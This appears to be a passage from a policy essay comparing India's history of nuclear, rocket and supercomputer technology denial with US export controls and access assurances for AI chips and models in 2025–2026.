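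Goswami argues that withholding technology achieves far less when one state does it alone than when a group of suppliers does it together. The Tarapur case partly supports this. When only the United States refused to supply fuel, India found a replacement supplier in under three years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule then ended French supply too, leaving India with fewer possible suppliers. But India did not change its policy, and Russia was willing to supply fuel under an exception to the rule.

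Washington kept safeguards at Tarapur by finding another supplier. The Act may also have influenced countries that depended more heavily on American fuel, though India's experience is no evidence of that. Indian negotiators learned from the cut-off that even a 30-year written promise could fail, and they remembered this when the two governments next discussed nuclear trade.

### The fuel assurances of 2007

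India and the United States settled the text of a new nuclear agreement in 2007, as part of the bargain that led to the NSG waiver. The agreement committed the United States to support an Indian "strategic reserve" of nuclear fuel to guard against supply interruptions over the lifetime of India's reactors. If supply still failed, the two governments would bring together friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore it.

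India also had much of this written into its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The preamble, as given in *Official Text of India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Part I* (2008), refers to "reliable, uninterrupted and continuous access to fuel supplies" from companies in several countries, and says India may take "corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign supply is disrupted. India thus linked its acceptance of inspections to continued fuel supply.

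These words have limited legal force. A preamble records the background to an agreement and does not normally create separate obligations. The parties also left "corrective measures" undefined. The United States promised to support a reserve, which is weaker than its 1963 promise to sell a stated quantity of fuel. In September 2008 President George W. Bush told Congress that the fuel assurances were political commitments that the agreement did not make legally binding. The United States also kept the right to suspend or end fuel supply on its own, as the Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney points out in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010).

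In practice, India was still better off than in 1963. The older agreement had tied Tarapur to one supplier and limited the fuel India could store, whereas the new arrangements provided for several suppliers and a large stock. Fuel already stored in India keeps a reactor running even if Congress passes another law, which a more strongly worded promise could not guarantee.

### The assurance of June 2026

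India asked for a similar assurance about AI less than two weeks after the order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, led a delegation to Washington for a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to build AI supply chains without China. On the sidelines, the delegation raised the danger of an AI "kill switch". India wanted to build advanced models into its digital infrastructure, but Krishnan argued that it could do so only if access was safe from sudden interruption, according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

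Krishnan told the South China Morning Post that US officials, in response, had mentioned that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). He added, "I think that was an assurance." He did not name the officials or mention a document. The promise was therefore spoken, and the public account of it comes from the Indian government.

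A few days later, Krishnan's quoted words were more cautious. *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) quotes him as saying that India was "given an understanding" of how the United States saw the issue. In the same report, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state, favours releasing models gradually to trusted partners. This is compatible with what Krishnan heard, but it may not help India much, because a government that has promised never to withdraw a model has a reason to take longer before allowing it abroad.

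It is also unclear whom the assurance binds. Carter wanted to send fuel in 1980 and had a signed agreement, yet he came within two votes of losing. The officials who spoke to Krishnan could hardly bind the Commerce Department, which can issue another order, or a future Congress.

The 1963 agreement did not guarantee India's fuel, but it was still worth having. It gave India a legal claim that Carter took seriously, and France took over the supply on its terms. India could also bargain with the used American fuel it held, which Washington did not want it to reprocess. A customer of a closed AI model has nothing similar to bargain with when access ends, and cannot stockpile access as a country can stockpile uranium.

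Neither government appears to have published a written version of the June assurance. The nearest thing is the San Francisco Declaration, which India, the United States and eight other countries signed on 15 November 2026. The signatories agreed to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). They plan to set up working groups, but the declaration does not grant automatic access to controlled technology, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026). Singapore also signed, and the next day BIS filed the rule that requires a licence for advanced chips going there.

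## The complaint of discrimination

Over Tarapur, India accused the United States of breaking a contract. Its older and broader complaint is that the nuclear rules themselves discriminate, and Indian diplomats were making it before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. The complaint combines three claims:

- The rules fix unequal classes of state.
- The privileged states do not keep their side of the bargain, which in the nuclear case meant disarming.
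- Controls that suppliers justify on security grounds also protect their commercial advantage.

### India's objections to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate at the disarmament talks in Geneva, made all three claims on 28 September 1967, five weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft of the treaty. His speech appears in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967).

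The draft banned only countries without nuclear weapons from making them. Trivedi argued that this gave the existing nuclear powers a licence to keep building them. In his version, every state would stop making nuclear weapons, and inspectors would check the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium in every country, including the United States and the Soviet Union. India would accept even wider inspections if they applied to everyone. He argued that any suspicion should fall on the countries that already had the weapons.

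The draft dealt with disarmament only in its preamble. The UN General Assembly had already resolved that the treaty should balance the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states, and Trivedi saw no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other". He asked for a separate article on disarmament. He also reminded the committee that British and French delegates had once argued that nuclear weapons would keep spreading until the existing nuclear powers stopped producing them.

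His commercial objection concerned nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as digging canals. The draft denied non-nuclear states this technology, and the United States proposed selling them the explosions as a service instead. Trivedi warned of a "super-commercial monopoly". *NPT@50*, a study from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, reports that Indian delegates also called such proposals "atomic apartheid".

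Supporters of the draft said it was unrealistic to expect the nuclear powers to accept limits on themselves. Trivedi replied that it was just as unrealistic to expect countries without nuclear weapons to welcome a treaty that made them less secure. China was a large part of India's worry. It had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. In July 1967 a speaker in India's parliament objected to a cut-off date that put China among the "privileged" nations (Parliament of India, 1967).

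### The test ban and "nuclear apartheid"

In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, so its division between nuclear and non-nuclear states no longer had an end date. A year later India refused to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which was harder to call discriminatory because it forbids nuclear explosions by any country. India had called for an end to testing in 1954 and had co-sponsored the UN resolution that began the negotiations.

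Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador, told the Conference on Disarmament in June 1996 that the proposed nuclear test ban left loopholes for the nuclear-weapon states. They could keep refining their weapons through computer simulation and laboratory work, using data from past explosions that a newcomer would not have. John Holum, head of the US arms control agency, had similarly said that a ban would "stop countries on the learning curve", according to NIAS's *India and the CTBT negotiations*, a participant's account. Ghose also wanted the treaty to be part of a timetabled plan to eliminate nuclear weapons.

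A late change to the draft hardened India's refusal. The treaty would now take effect only once 44 states with nuclear capability, including India, had ratified it. Ghose objected that a few countries were trying to impose obligations on India without its consent, according to the United Nations' *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told* (1996).

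At the same meeting Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, accused India of hypocrisy. India had turned down Pakistan's proposals for regional limits because it would accept only global measures that also bound the nuclear-weapon states. Akram pointed out that the test ban was such a measure and India had still rejected it. RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American negotiator called India "insincere" and said it only wanted to keep its nuclear option. India blocked the text in Geneva, but the General Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with only Bhutan and Libya joining India in voting against it.

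In May 1998 India tested five nuclear devices. That autumn Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and later foreign minister, defended the tests in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He wrote that most of the world already relied on nuclear weapons, either its own or an ally's, and that only Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. He called this difference in security standards "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

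Singh also explained why India had tested in 1998 and not earlier. He argued that India could leave its nuclear option unused as long as the world had not formally accepted anyone's arsenal, but the 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made five arsenals permanently legitimate. Meanwhile, China had helped Pakistan's weapons programme without penalty. He asked why deterrence should work in the West and be dangerous in India.

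Trivedi's remedy in 1967 was for the nuclear powers to stop building weapons. Singh later gave them a choice between disarming and accepting India as an equal, and the last part of his essay is headed "Join the Club".

### How well the claims hold up

The Non-Proliferation Treaty creates unequal classes of states, which its text defines by the date of their first nuclear test. Its defenders reply that an unequal rule can still make everyone safer. Thomas Graham led the American effort to extend the treaty in 1995, and Graham and Shaw (1998) link its extension to the view that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. This reply gained some support in 1998, when Pakistan tested 17 days after India's first explosions that year, leaving India to face an openly nuclear Pakistan. But the reply explains only why there should be few nuclear-weapon states, not why China should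 be one of them and India should not.

Defenders also point out that most states joined freely. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with India and 20 others abstaining, and nearly every country has since become a party. But many of those countries had an ally's nuclear protection, and India did not. Joining also became less voluntary after the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules in 1992, because a country that stayed out and kept some facilities closed to inspectors could buy very little nuclear technology.

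India's claim about disarmament has the best legal support. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found unanimously that states must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. The US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999. But the nuclear powers had done more than India acknowledged. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010) notes that at least four of the five had stopped producing plutonium for weapons, and China was believed to have stopped as well, while India was still building up its arsenal.

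The commercial claim was the weakest of the three. The United States and Russia eventually concluded that nuclear explosions had no advantage over conventional ones for civilian work. No country ever used the service that the treaty offered, so the feared monopoly was over something nobody wanted. The American nuclear industry also lobbied against the 1978 law that cut off Tarapur, according to Weiss. Reactor and fuel companies make money by exporting, so they had little reason to want India shut out.

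Critics also argue that India's own weapons programme explains its treatment. This is convincing for the supply controls, which followed a test that used a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes. Raja Ramanna, one of the bomb's designers, admitted in 1997 that the test "was not all that peaceful". But the programme cannot explain the treaty's two classes, because the negotiators settled on the 1967 cut-off seven years before India's first test.

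### Principle or bargaining

The Indian government's own papers suggest that it decided not to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) before it settled how to explain the decision. IDSA's study draws on three notes from April 1968. In one of them M. A. Husain, a delegate to the disarmament talks, doubted much of India's public case. He thought it hard to justify putting disarmament measures into a treaty about the spread of weapons, and he considered the distinction between peaceful and military explosives scientifically untenable. He still advised India to keep objecting to the nuclear powers' growing arsenals, in order to "justify our decision not to sign NPT".

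A committee of senior officials then told the delegation to vote for stronger disarmament provisions but to say that they did not go far enough. Husain also wanted India to play down the threat from China, partly because stressing it might lead the nuclear powers to offer better security guarantees. These would have been awkward for a government that had already decided not to sign.

By then the treaty contained an article on disarmament, roughly as Trivedi had asked. It had no production freeze or equal inspections, and nobody offered India a treaty with those terms. No one can therefore know whether India would have signed one, but the 1968 notes show that India did not expect to be persuaded.

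Something similar may have happened with the test ban. A participant in a discussion in Outlook India's *The Pralay Mythology* says India "had no intention of going along with CTBT". He recalls that India's foreign secretary expected no treaty for at least a decade, which would explain why India was happy to co-sponsor the negotiations.

Weiss calls India's approach a dual-track strategy of building weapons while criticising the regime and calling for disarmament. In 1995 India argued before the International Court of Justice that making nuclear weapons could not be lawful under any circumstances. Yet in 1981 it had made the plutonium core for at least one of its 1998 tests. Ramanna remembered Homi Bhabha, the founder of India's nuclear programme, saying that India should "first prove ourselves and then talk of Gandhi".

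The IDSA study agrees with Weiss about much of this but praises it as "astute statecraft". Other writers give more weight to status. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the 1998 tests to a new security consensus among Indian leaders and a "public thirst for international recognition". A critic in the South Asian magazine Himal rejected the security explanation, arguing that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier, and thought the talk of nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the real reasons for the tests.

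If India wanted status, its complaint could be both sincere and useful in bargaining. A government can resent being in the lower class of states and still be satisfied once it moves up. India also lost decades of nuclear trade by holding its position, and few governments would accept that for a debating point. Its resentment was probably real, but it was more about India's own place than about the existence of classes.

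### India's language after the 2008 exemption

India's behaviour after the suppliers exempted it in 2008 is a good test of this. If India had objected to unequal classes of countries as such, an exemption for India alone should not have satisfied it.

India still refuses to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and its ambassador Anupam Ray still called for "universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable" disarmament in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray in the Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons* (2025). But its tone towards the regime became much warmer. Another ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the General Assembly that India abides by the treaty's objectives and supports strengthening them, according to NDTV. Indian diplomats began to call their country "a responsible nuclear power", a phrase that appears in InDepthNews' *India ready to work with signatories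 of the nuclear ban treaty*.

India's votes have also aligned it with new partners. It joined the United States, Russia, Britain and France in opposing a UN resolution that, among other things, urged India, Israel and Pakistan to give up their nuclear weapons and join the treaty, according to domain-b's *Joining nuclear ban treaty out of question, India reiterates at UN meet*. In November 2024 it abstained on a resolution promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses of technology, according to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee* (2024). Rivalry with China, which had championed that initiative as an answer to export controls, may explain the abstention, but India still declined to support a cause it had once led.

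The remaining complaints were mostly about the limits of India's own exception. When the G8 countries agreed to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states outside the treaty, some Indian politicians protested that this violated the spirit of the 2008 deal. India bases its bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group on its own record and has not made access for other outsiders a condition. Pakistan, which has also applied, now asks for non-discriminatory membership criteria.

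### The complaint in AI

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 revived the old grievance by sorting countries into tiers. The Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* objected that the rule treated partners as "followers" and warned that investment and skilled workers would move to top-tier countries. Yet it also found that the cap was far above India's current demand, and that India could have bought all the chips it wanted for the next few years. The objection was therefore mainly about India's rank and future growth.

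American treatment of China added to the resentment, as it had in 1967. An article on the American law and policy site Just Security contrasts two visits in 2026. President Trump took Nvidia's chief executive to meet Xi Jinping and discuss selling more chips to China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio went to New Delhi and praised the partnership with India, but did not offer to sell it more chips.

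The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models provoked stronger language. Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam AI, an Indian model developer, had already warned of "technological colonisation". Three days after the directive, Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) said the directive lent weight to his warning. Colonisation is a charge about dependence, and it would still apply if Washington treated every foreign country equally badly. The directive nearly did that, because it distinguished only between Americans and foreigners.

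India's government has protested less than this language might suggest. In February 2026 it hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi, which had many panels on indigenous AI, according to Just Security. India joined Pax Silica the same month. In Washington in June, Indian officials asked for reliable access rather than equal treatment.

The claim about unequal classes applies only partly to AI. Indians have better grounds to call the AI export controls arbitrary than to call them apartheid. No treaty assigns countries to permanent classes, and India went from a capped tier to uncapped access in under two years. But the lack of a treaty also leaves India with fewer rights. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least promises its non-nuclear members peaceful technology, and its terms can change only by formal amendment. The US Commerce Secretary can add a country to the list for AI chips without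 that country's agreement.

The charge that privileged states break their side of the bargain does not carry over to AI, because the United States has not promised to limit its own AI development in return for restraint by others. The charge could apply if governments negotiate a treaty under which middle powers give up frontier models and the leading states promise to slow down or share the benefits.

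The commercial claim is stronger in AI than it was for nuclear power because the November 2026 rule exempts American cloud companies. The exemption puts local competitors in Malaysia or Brazil at a disadvantage, along with any Indian firm that wants to build there. Officials can argue, perhaps correctly, that American companies are easier to supervise, but the exemption still benefits those companies commercially. Chip sellers, however, dislike export controls much as reactor companies did, and Nvidia criticised the Diffusion Rule.

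The old replies to India's complaint are also harder to make about AI. No country consented to its chip tier, and India had done nothing comparable to its 1974 nuclear test that would explain its place in the middle tier. The safety argument also depends on how dangerous the technology is. The Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* calls the comparison with nuclear weapons an "incorrect frame" and describes AI as a general-purpose technology instead. If AI is mostly a tool for ordinary economic growth, restricting it harms India greatly while giving other countries little protection. This argument becomes less convincing as models get better at cyberattacks, from which India would also need protection.

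### What the complaint does in practice

In the nuclear case, calling the rules discriminatory made it politically difficult for any Indian government to accept them. In the Lok Sabha debate *India's position with regard to Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (1996), a member from another party congratulated the foreign minister on consulting everyone and uniting the country. A later prime minister who signed the treaty would have had to break that consensus.

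The effect has outlasted the original dispute. After the 1998 tests, India declared a moratorium on testing, and Singh wrote that only its signature on the CTBT was missing. India still had not signed in 2021, when its foreign secretary explained the refusal to the UN Security Council, according to Scroll.in. Yet IDSA's *CTBT at 20* points out that India voluntarily keeps the treaty's basic obligation. For a supplier state, this suggests that India may sometimes agree to do what a rule requires without formally accepting it.

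Other governments also shared India's complaint, at least while the text could still be changed. Sweden and Mexico proposed articles to fill gaps in the 1967 draft, and Romania, a Soviet ally, warned that the treaty could legalise the division of the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states. Such pressure helped to produce the article on disarmament. But most of these countries then signed, and by 1996 only two other countries voted with India. Other governments agreed with India's criticism but were unwilling to accept the consequences of refusing to sign.

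Finally, the complaint gave India something to trade. India's moratorium and its offer to make the moratorium legally binding were valuable to Washington because India had held out for so long. India may have a similar opportunity in AI. The Takshashila Institution advises India to resist joining any coalition that restricts open-weight models, since free Chinese models reduce India's dependence on American ones. Such a coalition would be much weaker without India, so Washington might have to offer India a written assurance of access to chips and models to get it to join.

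## What India built under denial: reactors, rockets and supercomputers

While India's diplomats protested, its engineers tried to build what other countries would not sell. Many Indians believe that the controls made the country self-reliant. Goswami, who holds a careful version of this view, grants that India paid heavily for its substitutes and waited decades for some, but argues that a country with its capabilities can turn denial into a long-term advantage. Testing that view requires knowing what India had before the denial, how long each substitute took, how well it worked and what India went on importing.

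### Reactors

India had a good start in reactors when Canada withdrew after the 1974 test. A Canadian-designed reactor of about 200 megawatts was already running in Rajasthan, and a twin was under construction beside it. Both used natural uranium as fuel and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to slow the neutrons that split the uranium. Indian engineers had the drawings and had worked alongside the Canadians, but they lost access to Canadian parts and the designers' advice.

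The twin entered service in 1981, about seven years after Canada left. Two similar reactors near Madras followed in 1984 and 1986, and the first reactor of a standard 220-megawatt Indian design started up at Narora around 1990. India had learned to design and make its own reactors, though other foreign suppliers helped. *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them*, a presentation to Indian industrialists (Siddhartha, 1996), reports that India began its heavy-water plants with French and West German equipment. The Soviet Union sold India heavy water until those plants produced enough.

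India's reactors stayed small for decades. Canada was running units of more than 500 megawatts at its Pickering station in 1971, and India did not have one of that size until 2005. India's 700-megawatt design first supplied electricity in 2021. Small units tend to produce more expensive electricity, because a reactor half the size needs more than half the staff and safety equipment. India's total nuclear capacity also fell far short of what officials had promised.

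| When officials set the target | Target | Actual capacity in the target year |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 20,000–25,000 megawatts by 1987 | About 1,000 megawatts |
| 1969 | 43,500 megawatts by 2000 | 2,720 megawatts |
| 1984 | 10,000 megawatts by 2000 | 2,720 megawatts |
| 2000s | 20,000 megawatts by 2020 | 6,780 megawatts |

India's atomic energy officials have usually blamed foreign restrictions for the missed targets. The physicist M. V. Ramana, whose book *The Power of Promise* (2012) is a critical history of the programme, gives that explanation little weight. He points to unrealistic planning and to an atomic energy department that answers to the prime minister and faces little outside scrutiny. The dates of the targets partly support him. Officials set the 1984 target ten years after Canada left, when they already knew what they could not buy, and still fell almost three-quarters short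 of it.

Denial clearly did damage in the 2000s, when India ran short of uranium. Its own ore is poor, and new mines opened slowly, partly because local people opposed them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule prevented India from importing the rest. Indian reactors ran at about 90 percent of capacity in 2002–03 and about 50 percent in 2008–09. Once the 2008 exemption allowed imports, the figure rose to about 80 percent within four years.

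India also still relies on foreign reactors. Two Russian units at Kudankulam, which India first agreed to buy in 1988, make up more than a fifth of the roughly 8,800 megawatts of nuclear capacity it had in 2025.

### Rockets

India's rocket engineers also had foreign help before they faced export controls. Siddhartha lists Soviet, French and German collaborations in the 1970s, and French technology went into the country's main liquid-fuel engine. The Indian space agency, ISRO, still lacked a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. Cryogenic engines get more push from each kilogram of propellant than other rocket engines in common use, which helps a launcher carry heavy communications satellites. They are hard to build because their pumps and seals have to work at about minus 253 degrees Celsius, the temperature needed to keep hydrogen liquid.

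In January 1991 ISRO ordered cryogenic engines from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos, along with the technology to make more. The United States objected that transferring the technology would break the missile control rules, and in May 1992 it sanctioned both agencies for two years. Russia gave way in 1993, and eventually supplied seven complete engines but not the technology to make them.

ISRO started its own engine project in 1994. Its new launcher first flew in 2001, with a Russian engine in the upper stage. The first Indian cryogenic stage flew in April 2010 and failed when a fuel pump stopped shortly after ignition. The next one flew in January 2014 and put a satellite of about two tonnes on course for its high orbit. After twenty years, India had an engine with roughly the thrust of the Russian one, whose design went back to the Soviet Moon programme of the 1960s.

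Denial was only one cause of the delay. In 1994 police arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led the cryogenic work, on spying charges that turned out to be false. Failed launches and a fuel leak added to the delay.

The delay also did little for American security. Crews must fuel a cryogenic rocket shortly before launch, so the technology is poorly suited to missiles that have to be ready at all times. India's long-range missiles used solid fuel, and their development continued.

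Goswami cites India's cheap satellite launches, which undercut established providers, as evidence that denial spurred innovation. Most of those launches used an older rocket that has no cryogenic engine and relies partly on the French-derived engine. India's larger rocket, which has a home-built cryogenic stage, began commercial launches only in 2022. India still pays foreign companies to launch its heaviest communications satellites, including a 4.7-tonne satellite that SpaceX launched in November 2024.

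### The Cray that India bought and the Cray that it did not

Supercomputers are the closest of the three cases to AI compute because they are general-purpose machines, and an outsider cannot easily tell what one is calculating. The same computer can forecast the monsoon or help design a warhead, so India and the United States argued as much about supervision as about the sale.

India wanted an American supercomputer for weather forecasting. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that it would produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150. American officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use it for weapons. They at first wanted Americans to operate the computer and to make surprise inspections. India refused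 on grounds of sovereignty, and by December 1986, after a year of deadlock, Washington had reportedly dropped both demands.

India also showed interest in a Japanese model. This was not much of a threat, because the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, had agreed in 1984 to coordinate their supercomputer sales to other countries (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*).

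India had asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24, but in October 1987 it settled for the single-processor X-MP/14, which Washington approved for sale at $20 million. Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* describes India as the first third-world country cleared to buy one. Asked in parliament why the government had accepted an inferior machine, the minister K. Natwar Singh replied that its processor was identical to those in the larger model and that it met India's needs (Rajya Sabha, 1987).

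The sale came with a ban on nuclear uses and with American officials on site to watch for breaches. They stayed until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). The monitoring seems to have worked. In 1992 the Times of India complained that the weather centre had turned away scientists who needed urgent calculations for a fighter aircraft and missiles. Cray's managers later cited the story as proof that the safeguards worked.

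They were citing it because they had just lost another Indian sale. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) describes a $10 million supercomputer that Cray built around 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years about how to keep it away from weapons work, and had still not decided when India pulled out in December 1992. By then the technology was 11 years old and no other buyer wanted the machine, so Cray kept it in a Wisconsin factory and used it to test spare parts.

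India got a weather computer, though a smaller one than it wanted, and Washington never formally refused the Bangalore machine. It restricted India's access mainly through delay, conditions and a cap on size. Later accounts tend to merge these events. *Supercomputing in India*, published by C-DAC, the Indian agency that built the substitute, says that India planned to buy a weather computer, the sale was denied, and the government then founded the agency.

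### The PARAM 8000

The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) started work in August 1988, ten months after Washington approved the weather computer. It had three years to build a machine with a peak speed of one gigaflops, or a billion arithmetic operations a second. India's fastest computers at the time peaked at less than a hundredth of that, according to Patnaik in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*. He says the project was motivated by delays in getting the Cray and a firm belief that India could do it.

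The belief had some basis. Cray made its machines fast by building a few very powerful processors, but it was also possible to link many cheap ones and divide the problem among them. In a weather model, for example, each processor can handle one patch of the map and exchange data only along the edges. In 1986, before the dispute over the Cray was settled, the National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore had built a small parallel computer of this kind, and Siddhartha records that it confirmed the method was feasible.

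C-DAC finished on time and within its budget of 375 million rupees. It built a 64-processor prototype in two years and completed the full 256-processor PARAM 8000 in the summer of 1991. The work took about 300 person-years and more than a million lines of software. An advanced Cray cost as much as 300 million rupees, according to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993). India had therefore gained the ability to build its own supercomputers for a little more than the price of one foreign machine.

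The processors that did the PARAM 8000's calculations came from Inmos, a British company that sold them openly. Patnaik writes that "only the chips were imported." Each chip could perform up to 4.25 million operations a second, so 256 of them could in theory reach the promised gigaflops. In real use the machine reached 100 to 200 megaflops, a tenth to a fifth of its peak.

Such a gap is normal for parallel machines, partly because of Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of a program has to run in sequence, then *n* processors can speed it up by a factor of at most 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*). With 5 percent in sequence and 256 processors, the limit is about 19, and all but one of the processors spend most of their time waiting. A Cray with one fast processor loses much less this way, and the X-MP/14 had a peak speed of a little over 200 megaflops. On many programs, the PARAM 8000 was therefore probably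 about as fast as the weather computer India already had, or somewhat slower.

Most of the added speed in C-DAC's next model came from Intel processors. In 1992 C-DAC found the Inmos chips underpowered and added a new Intel processor rated at 60 megaflops. Sixteen of these sustained as much work as the 256 Inmos chips in the earlier model. C-DAC's engineers deserve credit for a design that let users keep their programs when the processors changed.

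By 1993 the PARAM had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian institutes. Auerbach gives its price as $350,000, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray. He also reports that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray meant for Bangalore. That figure is hard to reconcile with the speeds Patnaik gives for real programs, and probably compares theoretical peak speeds.

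A fairer test came when engineers moved some of the weather centre's forecasting programs from its Cray to three Indian machines. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the PARAM version, told Martin and Raghuram that its results were inexact and its performance unstable. V. P. Bhatkar, the head of C-DAC, replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the benchmarks. Neither man was neutral, because C-DAC had built PARAM and Bhasin had since joined the company that sold Crays.

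The customers' later plans are better evidence. When American controls eased, the weather centre reportedly planned to buy another Cray. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built its own parallel computers because it could not get a Cray, reportedly planned to buy one too. The head of its computer division explained that the Indian machines would need modification for some high-speed work. By 1996 C-DAC had sold 30 machines, four of them abroad, but some of the most demanding users in India still preferred foreign machines when they could get them.

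### How ordinary chips overtook the American thresholds

American controls on supercomputers worked well until the later 1980s because officials could track each computer individually. The machines were huge, few existed, and a buyer needed the maker's help for years, so it was hard to get one secretly and keep it running (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*).

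As more companies made fast machines, regulators needed a general definition, and they chose one based on speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This is a calculated peak, like the TPP figure in today's AI chip rules. Any computer above the threshold needed a licence. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so a fixed threshold covered more and more of them. McLoughlin and Fergusson trace how often Washington had to change it. The figures from 1996 onwards are for a group of countries that included India, Pakistan, China and Russia.

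| Date | Computers that needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Above 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | Above 1,500 |
| January 1996 | Above 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
| July 1999 (announced) | Above 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilians |
| January 2001 | Above 85,000 |
| March 2002 | Above 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer. Intel's Itanium chip alone reportedly prompted the 2002 increase. One Itanium was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them reached 190,000.

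In *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart worked out when such a threshold makes sense. Some dangerous uses must need a very fast computer, some country of concern must be able to carry them out, and it must be possible to control the machines. The threshold then has to lie above the speed of the fastest computer that can't be controlled and below that of the fastest on the market. If makers build their best machines out of ordinary parts, this gap shrinks, and eventually no useful threshold is left. They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997, the figure that became the civilian limit for India's group.

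Congress's General Accounting Office, however, found no empirical evidence for those numbers in its *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998). Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to the American ones. The auditors believed that India's own machines were limited and that a country like India could not readily buy a computer above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions.

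Two years later, the same office's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) explained that the rules covered single machines and could not stop a country from linking many slower, uncontrolled ones. The two findings are compatible, because a foreign supercomputer was still hard to buy but the parts for a substitute were not. C-DAC had built the PARAM 8000 from such parts in 1991. In 2006 Washington replaced MTOPS with a measure in trillions of operations, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

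India's machines may have helped its case for the relaxation, but faster chips would have forced the thresholds up even without C-DAC. The same changes benefited China and Russia, and Johnston attributes the early ones mainly to lobbying by American computer makers who were losing sales. Some Indians still credit PARAM. Siddhartha ends with the missile scientist A. P. J. Abdul Kalam's saying, "Strength respects strength", after placing American concessions beside Indian achievements.

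India got round controls on supercomputers by buying freely available processors and wiring them together at home. The AI chip rules block that route because they apply to the processors themselves.

### India's machines today

Later PARAMs followed the same pattern. The PARAM 10000 of 1998 used Sun Microsystems processors and performed 100 billion operations a second, which made it the second-fastest computer in Asia, according to Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998). Its successor, PARAM Padma, used IBM processors and was ten times as fast, at a trillion operations a second. C-DAC had hoped to reach that speed by 1998 but did so about four years late. C-DAC designed a communications chip for these systems, but a foreign factory made it, as Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer* notes.

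India started its National Supercomputing Mission in 2015. Goswami counts 37 machines with a combined speed of around 40 petaflops, or 40,000 trillion operations a second, and estimates that about half of their content is indigenous. Their most powerful processors are still American. The fastest machine, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world in 2023. An American machine, El Capitan, reached more than 1,700 petaflops in late 2024, over forty times the combined speed of India's 37.

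The supercomputer fleet looks even smaller when compared with AI hardware. Nvidia rates one H100 at 67 teraflops for the high-precision arithmetic scientists use, so about 600 of these chips would match the fleet on paper. Under the Diffusion Rule of 2025, a single Indian buyer could have imported nearly three times that many in a year without any of them counting toward the national cap.

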